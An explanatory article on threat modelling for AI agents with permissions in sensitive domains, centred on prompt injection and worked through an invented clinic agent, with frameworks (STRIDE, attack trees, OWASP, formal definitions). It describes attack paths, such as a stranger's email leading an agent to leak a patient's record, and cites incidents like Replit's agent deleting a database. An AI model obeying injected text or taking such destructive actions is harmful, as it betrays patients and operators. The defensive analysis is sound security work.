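# Threat modelling for AI agents that read messages and hold permissions in sensitive domains

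## Agents, permissions and what a threat model contains

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads some input, picks an action, has ordinary software carry it out, and reads the result. People use agents to answer mail, search databases, book travel and pay bills. To do any of this, an agent needs permissions, meaning the actions its login credentials let it take and the data they let it use. It also has to read a lot of text that its owner didn't write. This combination creates a security problem, because someone who can't log in to the owner's systems can still send the agent an email, and the agent may do what the email tells it to.

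Threat modelling means writing down what one is protecting, from whom, what the attacker can reach and know, and what one is assuming. For agents, much of the work concerns the trick just described, called prompt injection. In *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of agents' tools still dominate the field. A threat model can leave out a real attacker or wrongly assume that people will catch something they miss in practice, so it needs checking against evidence of how real designs work, how people behave, and what happens in simulations and live attacks.

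### One stream of text

The loop starts with an operator, such as the company that deploys the agent, who writes standing instructions called the system prompt. A user types a request. Software joins the two into one long text and feeds it to the model, which predicts what should come next. The prediction may be an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like open a record or send a message. If it is a tool call, software outside the model executes it with the agent's permissions and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then processes the whole text again and predicts the next step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes agents in similar terms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

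After a few turns, the agent's input text holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, and perhaps a web page and two emails written by people neither of them has met. The strangers' words arrive in the same channel as the instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes trusted instructions and other data as sharing a "unified input", and uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that exploit this.

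Developers try to mark who wrote what by wrapping each stretch of text in system, user or tool-output tags. They train models to give these roles different authority, so that a model follows a user's commands but treats a tool's output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags determine how a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only from them. They then gave the probe text that read like a user's message but was inside tool-output tags. If the tags determined the model's representation, the probe should have rated this text as close to 0% user. In at least three models, the rating was about 79%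 or higher.

The ratings also correlate with behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (here, the share of attempts in which the agent leaked the data) rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation doesn't prove that confusion causes leaks, but it would be expected if models rely more on how text sounds than on its label.

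### From the confused deputy to prompt injection

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

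In Hardy's account, the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the extra permission. From then on the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that names a file and grants the right to write to it. A user could then give the compiler access only to files he already had rights to.

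An agent with a mailbox can be misused in the same way, because it acts with its own permissions on text that an outsider wrote. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the comparison explicitly, citing the local files, stored credentials and internal services that an agent can reach and its attacker can't. The agent is in one respect more exposed than the compiler, because an attacker can use any text the agent reads, whereas Tymshare's user had to use an input meant for file names.

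In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Users had just shown that a passage submitted for translation could make GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, follow instructions in the passage instead of translating it. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type SQL and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so the database never parses the data as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he didn't know how to stop the attack reliably. By April 2023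 he had added a note that the two-input fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

In those first examples, the attacker was usually the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks by someone else, which they called indirect prompt injection. They described how an attacker could leave the injected text on a web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, email it to an assistant that reads mail, or trick the user into pasting it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion software and test applications they built on GPT-4, and warned that an assistant able to both read and send email could spread an injection to other mailboxes. These qualitative demonstrations showed that such attacks can work but did not measure how often they succeed.

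### Injection and jailbreaking

NIST's taxonomy distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who types instructions meant to override the operator's. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, an ability NIST calls "resource control", and the user is often the victim.

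Jailbreaking instead targets the restrictions that developers place on a model's output, such as its refusal to help make a weapon. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people keep confusing the two terms. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) reports that he counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. The paper itself treats injection and jailbreaking as successive stages of one attack, since a planted document can also carry a jailbreak.

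Getting a chatbot to give forbidden advice means jailbreaking it, but an email may get an office agent to forward a file without a jailbreak, because forwarding files is part of the agent's ordinary work and its training gives it no reason to refuse. Nassi and colleagues point out that when a model would perform the requested action anyway, an attacker only needs to get the instruction into its input. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is therefore only a partial defence.

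### Why the SQL comparison misleads

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejected Willison's analogy in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues there that the analogy gives engineers false hope. Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Filters, special training and markings around untrusted text try to add this distinction. They can make attacks rarer, but David C thinks it "very possible" that nothing will ever stop them in the way parameterised queries stopped SQL injection.

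David C prefers Hardy's confused deputy, with one change. Engineers could fix a classical confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the designer should assume that it will sometimes be confused and limit the damage. To estimate that damage, the designer can imagine giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools and consider the worst the attacker could do. David C also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong thing to build it with.

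Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, mostly agree with the NCSC, although they put prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection and buffer overflows. Like the NCSC, they observe that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has none, and they conclude that the separation has to come from outside the model. They also learn from the earlier attacks that structural fixes worked where attempts to recognise malicious input had failed, and that lesson holds despite David C's objection. His claim that the problem is permanent is weaker, because it rests on how present models work and somebody may yet build one that works differently. The measurements do support him for the models that Ye and his co-authors probed.

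### What goes into a threat model

Security engineers often organise threat modelling around four questions: what are we working on, what could go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? NIST has worked through all four for systems that process genomic data in clinics and in research. The draft *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides for selected data. Research papers on agents usually concentrate on what could go wrong, and they describe it using a fairly standard set of parts.

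A threat model starts with the assets. Narisetty and colleagues list the integrity of consequential actions (tool calls that change, disclose or spend something outside the conversation) and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach. The threat model then covers the adversary and the adversary's access. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an adversary who "controls content, not code". This adversary can write an email, a support ticket or a product description that the agent will read, but can't alter the tools, the policy that governs them, or the software around the model.

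A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old cryptographic rule to assume the enemy knows the system, so its attacker knows the agent's tool descriptions and prompt templates. It separates access to the model from knowledge of the particular environment. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and can use them in computations, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read replies. Either attacker may or may not know what is currently in the victim's inbox. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers, found that attack research is moving from white-box attacks on bare models towards black-box attacks on agents, which is closer to a real outsider's position. Even an outsider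 gets some feedback. In the threat model of *Trident* (2026), a proposed defence for agents that handle email, payments and calendars, the attacker can't see what the model reads but can see effects that reach the outside world, such as a message arriving at an address he controls, and can adapt his text to the defence.

In *Trident*, the attacker tries to make the agent call tools in ways the user did not intend to permit, such as paying an unknown account.

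The remaining part of a threat model is its assumptions, which can differ in ways that are easy to miss. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* places the model outside its trust boundary, the line between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) counts the model's weights among the trusted components. These assumptions are compatible, because one can trust that nobody has tampered with the weights and still distrust what the model writes after it has read a hostile email. But a reader comparing the two defences has to notice the difference.

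Assumptions about people matter more here. *Trident* assumes the user is trustworthy and relies on them to review proposed tool calls and confirm changes to the policy. *Taming OpenClaw* excludes social engineering, or deceiving people, when it happens outside the agent's own channels. These limits are reasonable, since research has to stop somewhere. But Greshake's group had already described an attack that depends on a user pasting in the wrong text, and Narisetty's group concedes that treating the user's input as trustworthy can be a mistake. A staged attack, in which each step makes the next possible, may begin with a phone call to the receptionist, and a guarantee that assumes the receptionist's judgement is sound doesn't cover that attack.

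No single threat model fits every system. Whether an injection succeeds depends on more than its wording, so *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, some of which describe the system under attack.

### A clinic's office agent

A domain is sensitive if a single wrong disclosure or action can cause harm that is serious, regulated by law, or irreversible. Health care and finance both qualify. An apology can settle a bad restaurant booking, but a clinic that mails a diagnosis to the wrong person can't take it back. An attack success rate doesn't measure how severe the harm is. In CAISI's example, a hijacked agent that sends one harmless email and another that emails out a large amount of its user's data each count as one success.

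An invented clinic has an office agent with four permissions. It can read incoming messages from patients, open any patient's record, make, move or cancel appointments, and send mail from the clinic's address. Here is what the agent reads in a day, and who can add text to each source.

| What the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The clinic's manager and the software supplier |
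| Requests from staff | Receptionists and clinicians who have logged in |
| Incoming messages | Anyone who knows the clinic's address, patient or not |
| Patients' records | Clinic staff, but also outside laboratories, hospitals whose letters staff have filed, and patients who fill in forms |
| Appointment calendar | Staff, and patients through the box for the reason for a visit |
| Its own sent mail and the replies | The agent, anyone it quoted, and anyone who answers |

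The clinic intends the agent to take instructions from the people in the first two rows of the table and to treat everyone else in it as a source of information. The assets are the records, the calendar and patients' trust in mail from the clinic. The most likely adversary is someone who doesn't know which model the clinic uses but can send a message, study the reply and try again. He might want to see another patient's record or cancel somebody's appointment. If a receptionist approves outgoing mail, the threat model also includes an assumption about how carefully the receptionist reads it when busy.

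The rule about dropping privileges seems to fit this case well. The agent should not be able to open anything while it handles a stranger's message, and should have access only to the patient's own record while it handles a patient's message. But a sender's name on an email is weak proof of who wrote it. The record may also contain a letter from a hospital, which has no right to change the clinic's calendar. Under a strict reading of the rule, the agent's privileges drop again when it reads that letter, and it can no longer move the appointment the patient wrote about.

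## Building a threat model from the system's design

A threat modeller can do a lot with a diagram of the system before anyone attacks it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) adapts NIST's general guide to risk assessment for this purpose and applies it to a deployment much like the clinic's, a solo developer's booking business whose agent answers customers' email. The clinic can follow roughly the same steps.

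### Data flows, writers and permissions

The first step is a data flow diagram, which shows where the system stores data, what software processes it, who sends and receives it, and what moves between them. At the clinic, arrows run into the agent's input text from the mailbox, the patients' records, the calendar, staff requests and the standing instructions. Arrows run out to the calendar and to outgoing mail. An easily forgotten arrow runs from outgoing mail back to the mailbox, because people reply and quote what the agent wrote.

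Next to each source, the modeller lists everyone who can add text to it. The clinic's list already includes patients and outside laboratories. *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), also includes attackers who take over an outside service that the agent relies on. A criminal who gets into the laboratory's mail account can add text wherever the diagram shows the laboratory doing so.

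The modeller then sorts the agent's permissions by what each one does and whether anyone can undo it. Opening a record changes nothing outside the agent, but it copies the record into the agent's input text, and a later tool call can send it outside the clinic. Staff can restore a cancelled appointment if they notice before another patient takes the slot, but nobody can reverse a sent email. The harm also depends on the circumstances. The clinic can easily rebook a routine check-up, but a patient who misses a scan may lose the date of an operation.

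Next, the modeller marks the trust boundaries. One lies between the mailbox and the agent. Another runs through each patient's record, because a doctor's note and a hospital's letter sit in the same file. A third separates the model from its tools. Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted source of code whose output needs checking before it runs. A fourth lies between the agent and the receptionist who approves its mail, because the receptionist reads text that a stranger may have influenced the agent to write.

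### Tracing and ranking the paths

After marking up the diagram, the modeller follows the arrows from every source an outsider can write to until reaching a consequential action. These are the clinic's main paths, worst first.

| Where the text enters | What the agent might do | Can the clinic undo it? | What the clinic assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message from anyone | Open another patient's record and mail it to the sender | No | The receptionist notices the wrong recipient |
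| A message, or the box for the reason for a visit | Send patients misleading mail from the clinic's address | No, but it can send a correction | The receptionist reads every email before approving it |
| A letter that staff have filed in a record | Mail that record to an outside address | No | Laboratories and hospitals keep their accounts secure |
| A message in a patient's name | Cancel or move the patient's appointment | Usually, if someone notices in time | The sender's address shows who wrote the message |

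The first path ranks highest because anyone can start it with one message and the harm is permanent. The filed letter could do similar damage, but the attacker needs a staff member to file it. Someone else could reasonably swap the second and third rows. The last column is the most useful part of the table because each entry is a claim the clinic can check. Two of the four entries depend on the receptionist.

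In every row, the clinic assumes that nobody has stolen a staff login and that the supplier's software does what the supplier intended. It should write these assumptions down too, because an attack that breaks either one makes the whole table unreliable.

### STRIDE and attack trees

Tracing paths finds only the harms the modeller thought to look for. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, widens the search with a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

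At the clinic, spoofing means writing to the agent in a patient's name. Tampering means changing data without permission, such as moving somebody else's appointment. Repudiation means denying an action when no evidence proves otherwise, which is possible if the log records that the agent cancelled an appointment but not whose message prompted it. Information disclosure means leaking a patient's record. Denial of service means stopping the agent from answering real patients, for example by flooding its mailbox. Elevation of privilege means gaining permissions that nobody granted, and a stranger who gets the agent to open a record has in effect done this without logging in. Going through this checklist reveals two threats missing from the clinic's table, repudiation and denial of service.

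An attack tree starts from one harm and works backwards. Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. The harm goes at the top, and the steps that lead to it go below. An attacker needs all of the steps joined by AND, but only one of those joined by OR. To get a patient's record out of the clinic, the attacker must get an instruction to the agent, have it open the record, and get the contents out. The instruction could arrive in a message, a filed letter or a calendar entry, so blocking one of these leaves two others. Blocking every way of getting the contents out would stop the attack, even if the agent has already opened the record.

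Van hamme and colleagues use such trees to score risks. They rate each route as low, moderate or high in likelihood, based on how well the attacker's skills fit it and how well existing controls resist it. Where the attacker has a choice, they take the highest rating, because he will pick the easiest route. Where he needs several things at once, they take the lowest of the results. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the likelihood of route $i$ to requirement $j$, the likelihood of the whole attack is

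$$L = \min_j \max_i \ell_{ij}.$$

They then combine this with a rating of the impact to get a risk score, where 9 counts as very high.

In the main example, a malicious customer wants other customers' personal data, and the default setup scores 9 for risk. Running the agent's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, left the score at 9 because the tool that sent email ran outside the sandbox and the agent's chat replies could also carry data out. Adding a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removed risky links from replies then lowered the score to 3. The rating for the injection itself stayed high, since reading customers' email is the agent's job. These scores are expert ratings, not the results of attacks, but the tree does show how a sensible control can leave the overall risk unchanged when other routes remain open.

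### What the agent-specific frameworks add

Several organisations have catalogued what can go wrong with agents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software flaws, considers STRIDE too focused on traditional vulnerabilities to use on agents without extending it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), now at version 1.1, lists 17 threats. It helps readers choose among them with six questions about whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs human involvement, and works with other agents.

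The clinic's agent works alone, so the clinic can skip threats between agents. But the agent depends on people, and the question about them leads to two threats that have no category in STRIDE. An attacker can overwhelm a human reviewer with so many requests, or such complicated ones, that the reviewer approves them without much thought. The attacker can also use a hijacked agent to deceive somebody who trusts it. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an assistant gives an employee the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and the employee pays the attacker without anyone having to hack the payment system.

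To compile the guide, OWASP reasoned from a reference design of an agent and drew on earlier work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and companies. Its shorter *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025, lists goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts and practitioners with contributing.

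Sotiropoulos and his co-authors illustrate most of the ten risks with incidents and write that these "are not theoretical risks". In one incident, somebody planted a destructive instruction in Amazon's coding agent, but OWASP's own guide reports that it failed to work as intended. In another, Replit's coding agent deleted a database with no attacker involved. The incidents show that such failures can happen but not how often, so the Top 10 is best read as a record of what experts worry about.

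The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into layers and looks for threats in each. It began as a blog post by one practitioner, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025). The original seven layers run from the underlying model, through data, agent software and hosting, to the surrounding ecosystem of agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, version 2.0 has ten layers in three groups, with governance, safety, monitoring and identity management cutting across the rest. For the clinic, the framework is mostly useful for finding threats it might otherwise miss. A manager who has focused on hostile email, for example, may not have considered who can read the logs.

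MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE compiles it from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, which are groups authorised to attack systems to find their weaknesses. ATLAS is therefore a useful source of branches for an attack tree. One entry, which Dehghantanha cites, covers prompts that replicate themselves. Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025, based on its own tests of agents and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse.

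These catalogues agree about a lot, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they aren't independent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's taxonomy cites OWASP's guide, and that two leaders of Microsoft's red team and a NIST researcher sat on the review board for the Top 10.

Finding a threat's name in a catalogue also doesn't tell the clinic what to do about it. OWASP's guide puts agent hijacking under both tool misuse and goal manipulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares five documented attacks and finds that some with the same OWASP label need entirely different defences. The sample is small, and the survey derives the defences from its own layered scheme, so a different scheme might divide them differently. Still, "prompt injection" covers both a hostile email and a hostile letter that staff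 filed last year, and a filter on incoming mail would check only the email.

### When every component passes review

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, security architect Schneider (2026) raises a more serious objection to the usual practice of analysing one component at a time. Schneider imagines a team applying STRIDE to an office assistant this way. The mailbox requires authentication, the search system filters what it retrieves, only authorised people can change the model's instructions, and each tool checks permissions. Every component passes, yet a single email can still make the assistant leak private data, with each part doing something its designers had allowed. Researchers showed this with the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

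The objection applies to the clinic. The mail server accepts messages from the public, the records system opens a file when the agent presents valid credentials, and the mail tool sends from the clinic's own address. The worst path in the clinic's table uses all three as intended, so a reviewer who approves each one separately also allows the leak.

The objection is weaker against threat modelling as a whole. The compiler Hardy described in 1988 had the same problem, and a reviewer who follows data across trust boundaries has a fair chance of spotting it. Schneider concedes this, writing that such an attack looks compliant when one applies STRIDE to each component, but not when one applies it to the attack path. He keeps STRIDE for the components and adds scenarios.

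Each scenario begins with something concrete, such as hidden instructions in a document the agent will summarise. The team traces it through five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and communication with other agents. At each zone, they ask what could go wrong, which control would stop it, and what happens if that control fails. They turn the worst scenarios into attack trees, choose controls, and then try to defeat those controls on paper.

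Ling and colleagues argue that the most consequential failures usually happen in transitions, such as when a tentative plan becomes an action or when an agent retrieves an old note as trusted context. Dehghantanha draws attacks as a graph in which each arrow is labelled with the technique used and the conditions it needs, so a defender can see which step to block. Kill-chain models treat multi-stage attacks in much the same way.

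Schneider's evidence is his experience of reviewing real systems, plus worked examples. That is enough to show that component reviews can miss an attack. Testing whether teams who use scenarios find more attacks than teams who don't would require comparing them on the same system. Scenarios also have a weakness, because a team can't examine one it hasn't thought of. A checklist makes the team look at every component, so the clinic should use both scenarios and a checklist.

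Schneider also connects the trees to auditing. In May 2026, OWASP published a mapping from its Top 10 to AIUC-1, a standard under which outside auditors certify agents. A team can use the mapping to find which audit requirements apply to each branch of a tree. OWASP cautions that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so an agent could meet every listed requirement and still have an open attack path.

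### Two short design rules

Few small clinics will draw attack trees. Two rules of thumb give a quicker answer.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it away. Schneider recommends checking every type of session and removing one of the properties wherever all three occur together. The clinic's agent has all three. The clinic could stop it from sending mail once it has opened a record, and have it leave a draft for staff instead.

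Removing a property can be harder than it sounds. In Van hamme's example, the sandbox seemed to cut off outside communication but left two ways out. At the clinic, if a busy receptionist sends the agent's draft without reading it, the agent can still communicate with the outside world, just more slowly.

Under Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does. The main difference from the trifecta is that the rule also covers changing state, which means altering something outside the conversation.

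That phrase matters because attackers can do harm without sending anything out. Suppose the clinic builds a narrower agent that reads messages and manages the calendar but can't open records or send mail. It passes the trifecta test because it has no way to leak anything, but a stranger's message might still get it to cancel every appointment on Tuesday. Under Meta's rule, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision if the clinic classifies its calendar as a sensitive system. If the clinic decides that a list of booked slots isn't sensitive, the agent has only two, and the rule permits it to run unsupervised.

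Neither rule deals with damage that no attacker intended. Van hamme and colleagues describe a case in which a developer makes a routine request and the agent responds with a database update that lacks the condition limiting it to certain rows. The error could corrupt customers' bookings and trigger mistaken refunds, even though no untrusted text was involved. They rate this risk at 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the rating to 3, because the agent can no longer change the data. For records that people rely on, such as a list of allergies, limiting who can write to them is at least as important as limiting what information can leave the system.

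### Gaps in the research, and the government's questions

A modeller who fills in an attack tree from published work will inherit the gaps in that work. Of the 247 papers Ling and colleagues reviewed, 93 cover web browsing and 63 cover software engineering, while 34 cover finance tools and 28 cover health care. Prompt injection appears as a threat in 142 papers and the poisoning of an agent's memory in 24. Only 47 papers primarily concern systems with several agents. Research on defences is similarly uneven, with plenty of work on the route from a prompt to a tool and much less on tracking where stored information came from or withdrawing it later.

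As Ling's team notes, these numbers measure researchers' attention. They don't show that memory poisoning is rare or that health care is safe. More than two thirds of the papers are preprints, which may change before publication. The count does suggest that the clinic should be wary of relying on the literature for delayed attacks. The clinic would find a lot about hostile messages but rather little about a hostile letter that sits in a patient's record for months before the agent reads it.

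Researchers also measure attack success far more often than the side effects of defences: 129 papers report attack success rate, while 22 report whether the agent remained useful, 8 report delay and 7 report cost. A defence that made the agent refuse everything would score very well on attack success rate, but the agent would be useless to the clinic.

In January 2026, the US government's CAISI invited developers, deployers and researchers to comment on many of the same problems through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request was limited to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It covered three kinds of risk: hostile data in training or in use, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and harm from uncompromised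 models that pursue the wrong objective.

Several of CAISI's questions are relevant to the clinic. CAISI asked how to assess a particular agent, given that not every threat applies to every system. It asked how far organisations use rollbacks to reverse unwanted actions, and how they manage an agent's dealings with people who aren't its users, who in the clinic's case include every patient who writes in. It also asked about human approval of consequential actions, and how mature each kind of control is in research and in practice.

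The notice points to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls and describes organisations applying two familiar principles to agents: least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs, and zero trust, which means verifying each request instead of trusting it because it comes from inside the network. The NCSC's advice to limit what a confused agent can do fits well with both. But CAISI also asked whether some established practices might be inappropriate for agents. Meanwhile, Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, complain that companies already run agents in production but have not put threat models for them into practice.

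### Possible paths and likely ones

A design analysis can show that an attack path exists, but not how likely anyone is to take it or how often they would succeed. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings in an attack tree come from experts' judgement. They deliberately use coarse scales and suggest calibrating them with data from red-teaming or from the logs of working systems. They also note that a tree can only include techniques the analyst knows or finds in the catalogues.

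Their formula for combining ratings also adds some error, which probabilities can illustrate. Suppose an attacker has three ways to get data out, each with an independent 30% chance of working. If he can try them all, he succeeds about 66% of the time, but taking the highest figure gives 30%. Now suppose he needs two steps to work, each with an independent 50% chance. He succeeds 25% of the time, but taking the lowest figure gives 50%. The score can therefore be too low or too high. Van hamme's team acknowledges that it may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact, and recommends looking at the full set of paths as well as the easiest one.

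More precise numbers don't necessarily help, because the result depends on whether the controls fail independently. In the 2026 talk *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider suggests giving each control in the tree a bypass rate and recalculating. His examples are a filter that blocks about 85% of injections and a safeguard on the agent's goals that works about 70% of the time. If they fail independently, 4.5% of attacks get past both, but if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the safeguard, 15% do. An attacker who can study the agent's replies and try again will look for wording that gets past both, so the clinic would need to test the two controls together against a determined attacker.

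## Formal definitions of the attacker and of authorised action

The clinic's table of attack paths lists several harms but does not define when a tool call is unauthorised. A receptionist would usually recognise one, but software needs an explicit rule, and so does anyone who wants to prove that a defence works.

### The agent as a function

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write one turn of an agent as

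$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t).$$

Here $t$ is the turn number, $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent, $I_{\text{sys}}$ is the operator's system instruction and $I_u$ is the user's request. $H_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier tool calls and their results, and $C_t$ is content retrieved from outside, such as an email. The output $T_t$ is either a pair $(f, \text{args})$, containing a tool's name and the values to pass to it, or $\varnothing$ if the agent calls no tool.

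Suppose a patient called Ana messages a clinic to move her check-up from Tuesday to Thursday, and a receptionist asks the clinic's agent to deal with the message. $I_{\text{sys}}$ contains the clinic's standing instructions, $I_u$ is the receptionist's request, and $C_t$ is Ana's message. $T_t$ might be a call to the calendar tool with Ana's name and a time on Thursday.

With this notation, researchers can define an attacker by listing the inputs he can change. In an indirect injection, Ying and colleagues let him replace $C_t$ with $C_t \oplus \delta$, the same content with his text $\delta$ added. He can't change the agent, the system instruction or the tools, and the user's request is honest. In a direct injection, he changes $I_u$ instead. The attacker in *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) can also write the descriptions from which the agent learns what its tools do. A defence that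 stops the first attacker may therefore fail against the *ToolFence* attacker.

The formula lists its four inputs separately, but the model receives them as one stream of text. After the agent reads a hostile email, that email is also part of $H$ on the next turn.

### Four conditions on a tool call

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that no action is a violation in itself. Deleting a file is fine if its owner requested it and harmful if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. They judge each call against its context, which includes the user's request, the history, the agent's memory, which sources have proved their identity, and who may access what. A call is secure if it meets four conditions, shown here for the receptionist's request.

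| Property | What it requires | How the agent could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The user's objective is permitted, and the steps so far still serve it | It starts rearranging other patients' appointments |
| Action alignment | The next call serves the objective | It opens another patient's record |
| Source authorisation | The instructions behind the call come from authenticated sources | It gives Ana a slot reserved for emergencies because her message told it to |
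| Data isolation | Everyone whose data is in the call may send it to that destination | Its reply to Ana quotes another patient's letter |

The agent should pass if it only opens Ana's record, moves her check-up to an ordinary slot and tells her the new time. Ana isn't an authenticated source, but the receptionist told the agent to act on her message.

To check the conditions, Siu and colleagues define five idealised "oracle functions", which specify the information a checker would need but not how to obtain it. One extracts the objective from the user's request. Two others determine whether the history and the next call serve that objective. A fourth identifies which inputs caused the call, and the last traces each input to its source.

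The emergency slot exposes a problem in the formula that combines the conditions. Giving Ana that slot does serve the objective of moving her appointment, but only staff should be able to hand it out. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which text on a recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment method to use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task. Yet their formula, put into words, is

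$$\text{secure} = \text{task} \land \text{action} \land (\text{sources} \lor \text{action}) \land \text{flows},$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". "Sources" is true if every instruction behind the call came from an authenticated source, and "flows" is true if data isolation holds. The "or" is there so that an agent can follow a recipe its user has chosen. But the formula already requires "action" to be true, and whenever it is, the bracket is true as well. The whole thing reduces to

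$$\text{secure} = \text{task} \land \text{action} \land \text{flows},$$

and source authorisation drops out. The formula therefore permits the payment that the text forbids, and it doesn't support the claim that all four properties are necessary.

One fix would be to trace the source of each value in a tool call separately. For example, the day of Ana's appointment may come from her message, but permission to use an emergency slot has to come from staff. ToolFence works roughly this way.

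The oracles are the harder problem. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably identify which inputs caused a model's action. In practice, another language model often has to judge whether a call serves the user's objective, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. Siu and colleagues derived their list by classifying attacks from 87 papers, and they don't claim it is complete. It also handles combinations of actions poorly. For example, copying a private file into a folder and later making the folder public may each be harmless, but together they expose the file.

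### Comparing an agent with a copy that never obeys strangers

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids judging what an action is for. He compares the agent with a reference copy that follows the same plan under the same monitor, the software that allows or refuses each tool call. The only difference is that the copy's model never obeys outside content. If an attacker can tell from what he observes which of two possible secrets a system holds, that pair of secrets is a leak. The agent is relatively secure if

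$$\text{leaks}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \text{leaks}(\text{copy}),$$

meaning that the attacker can't learn anything by injection that he couldn't have learned from the copy.

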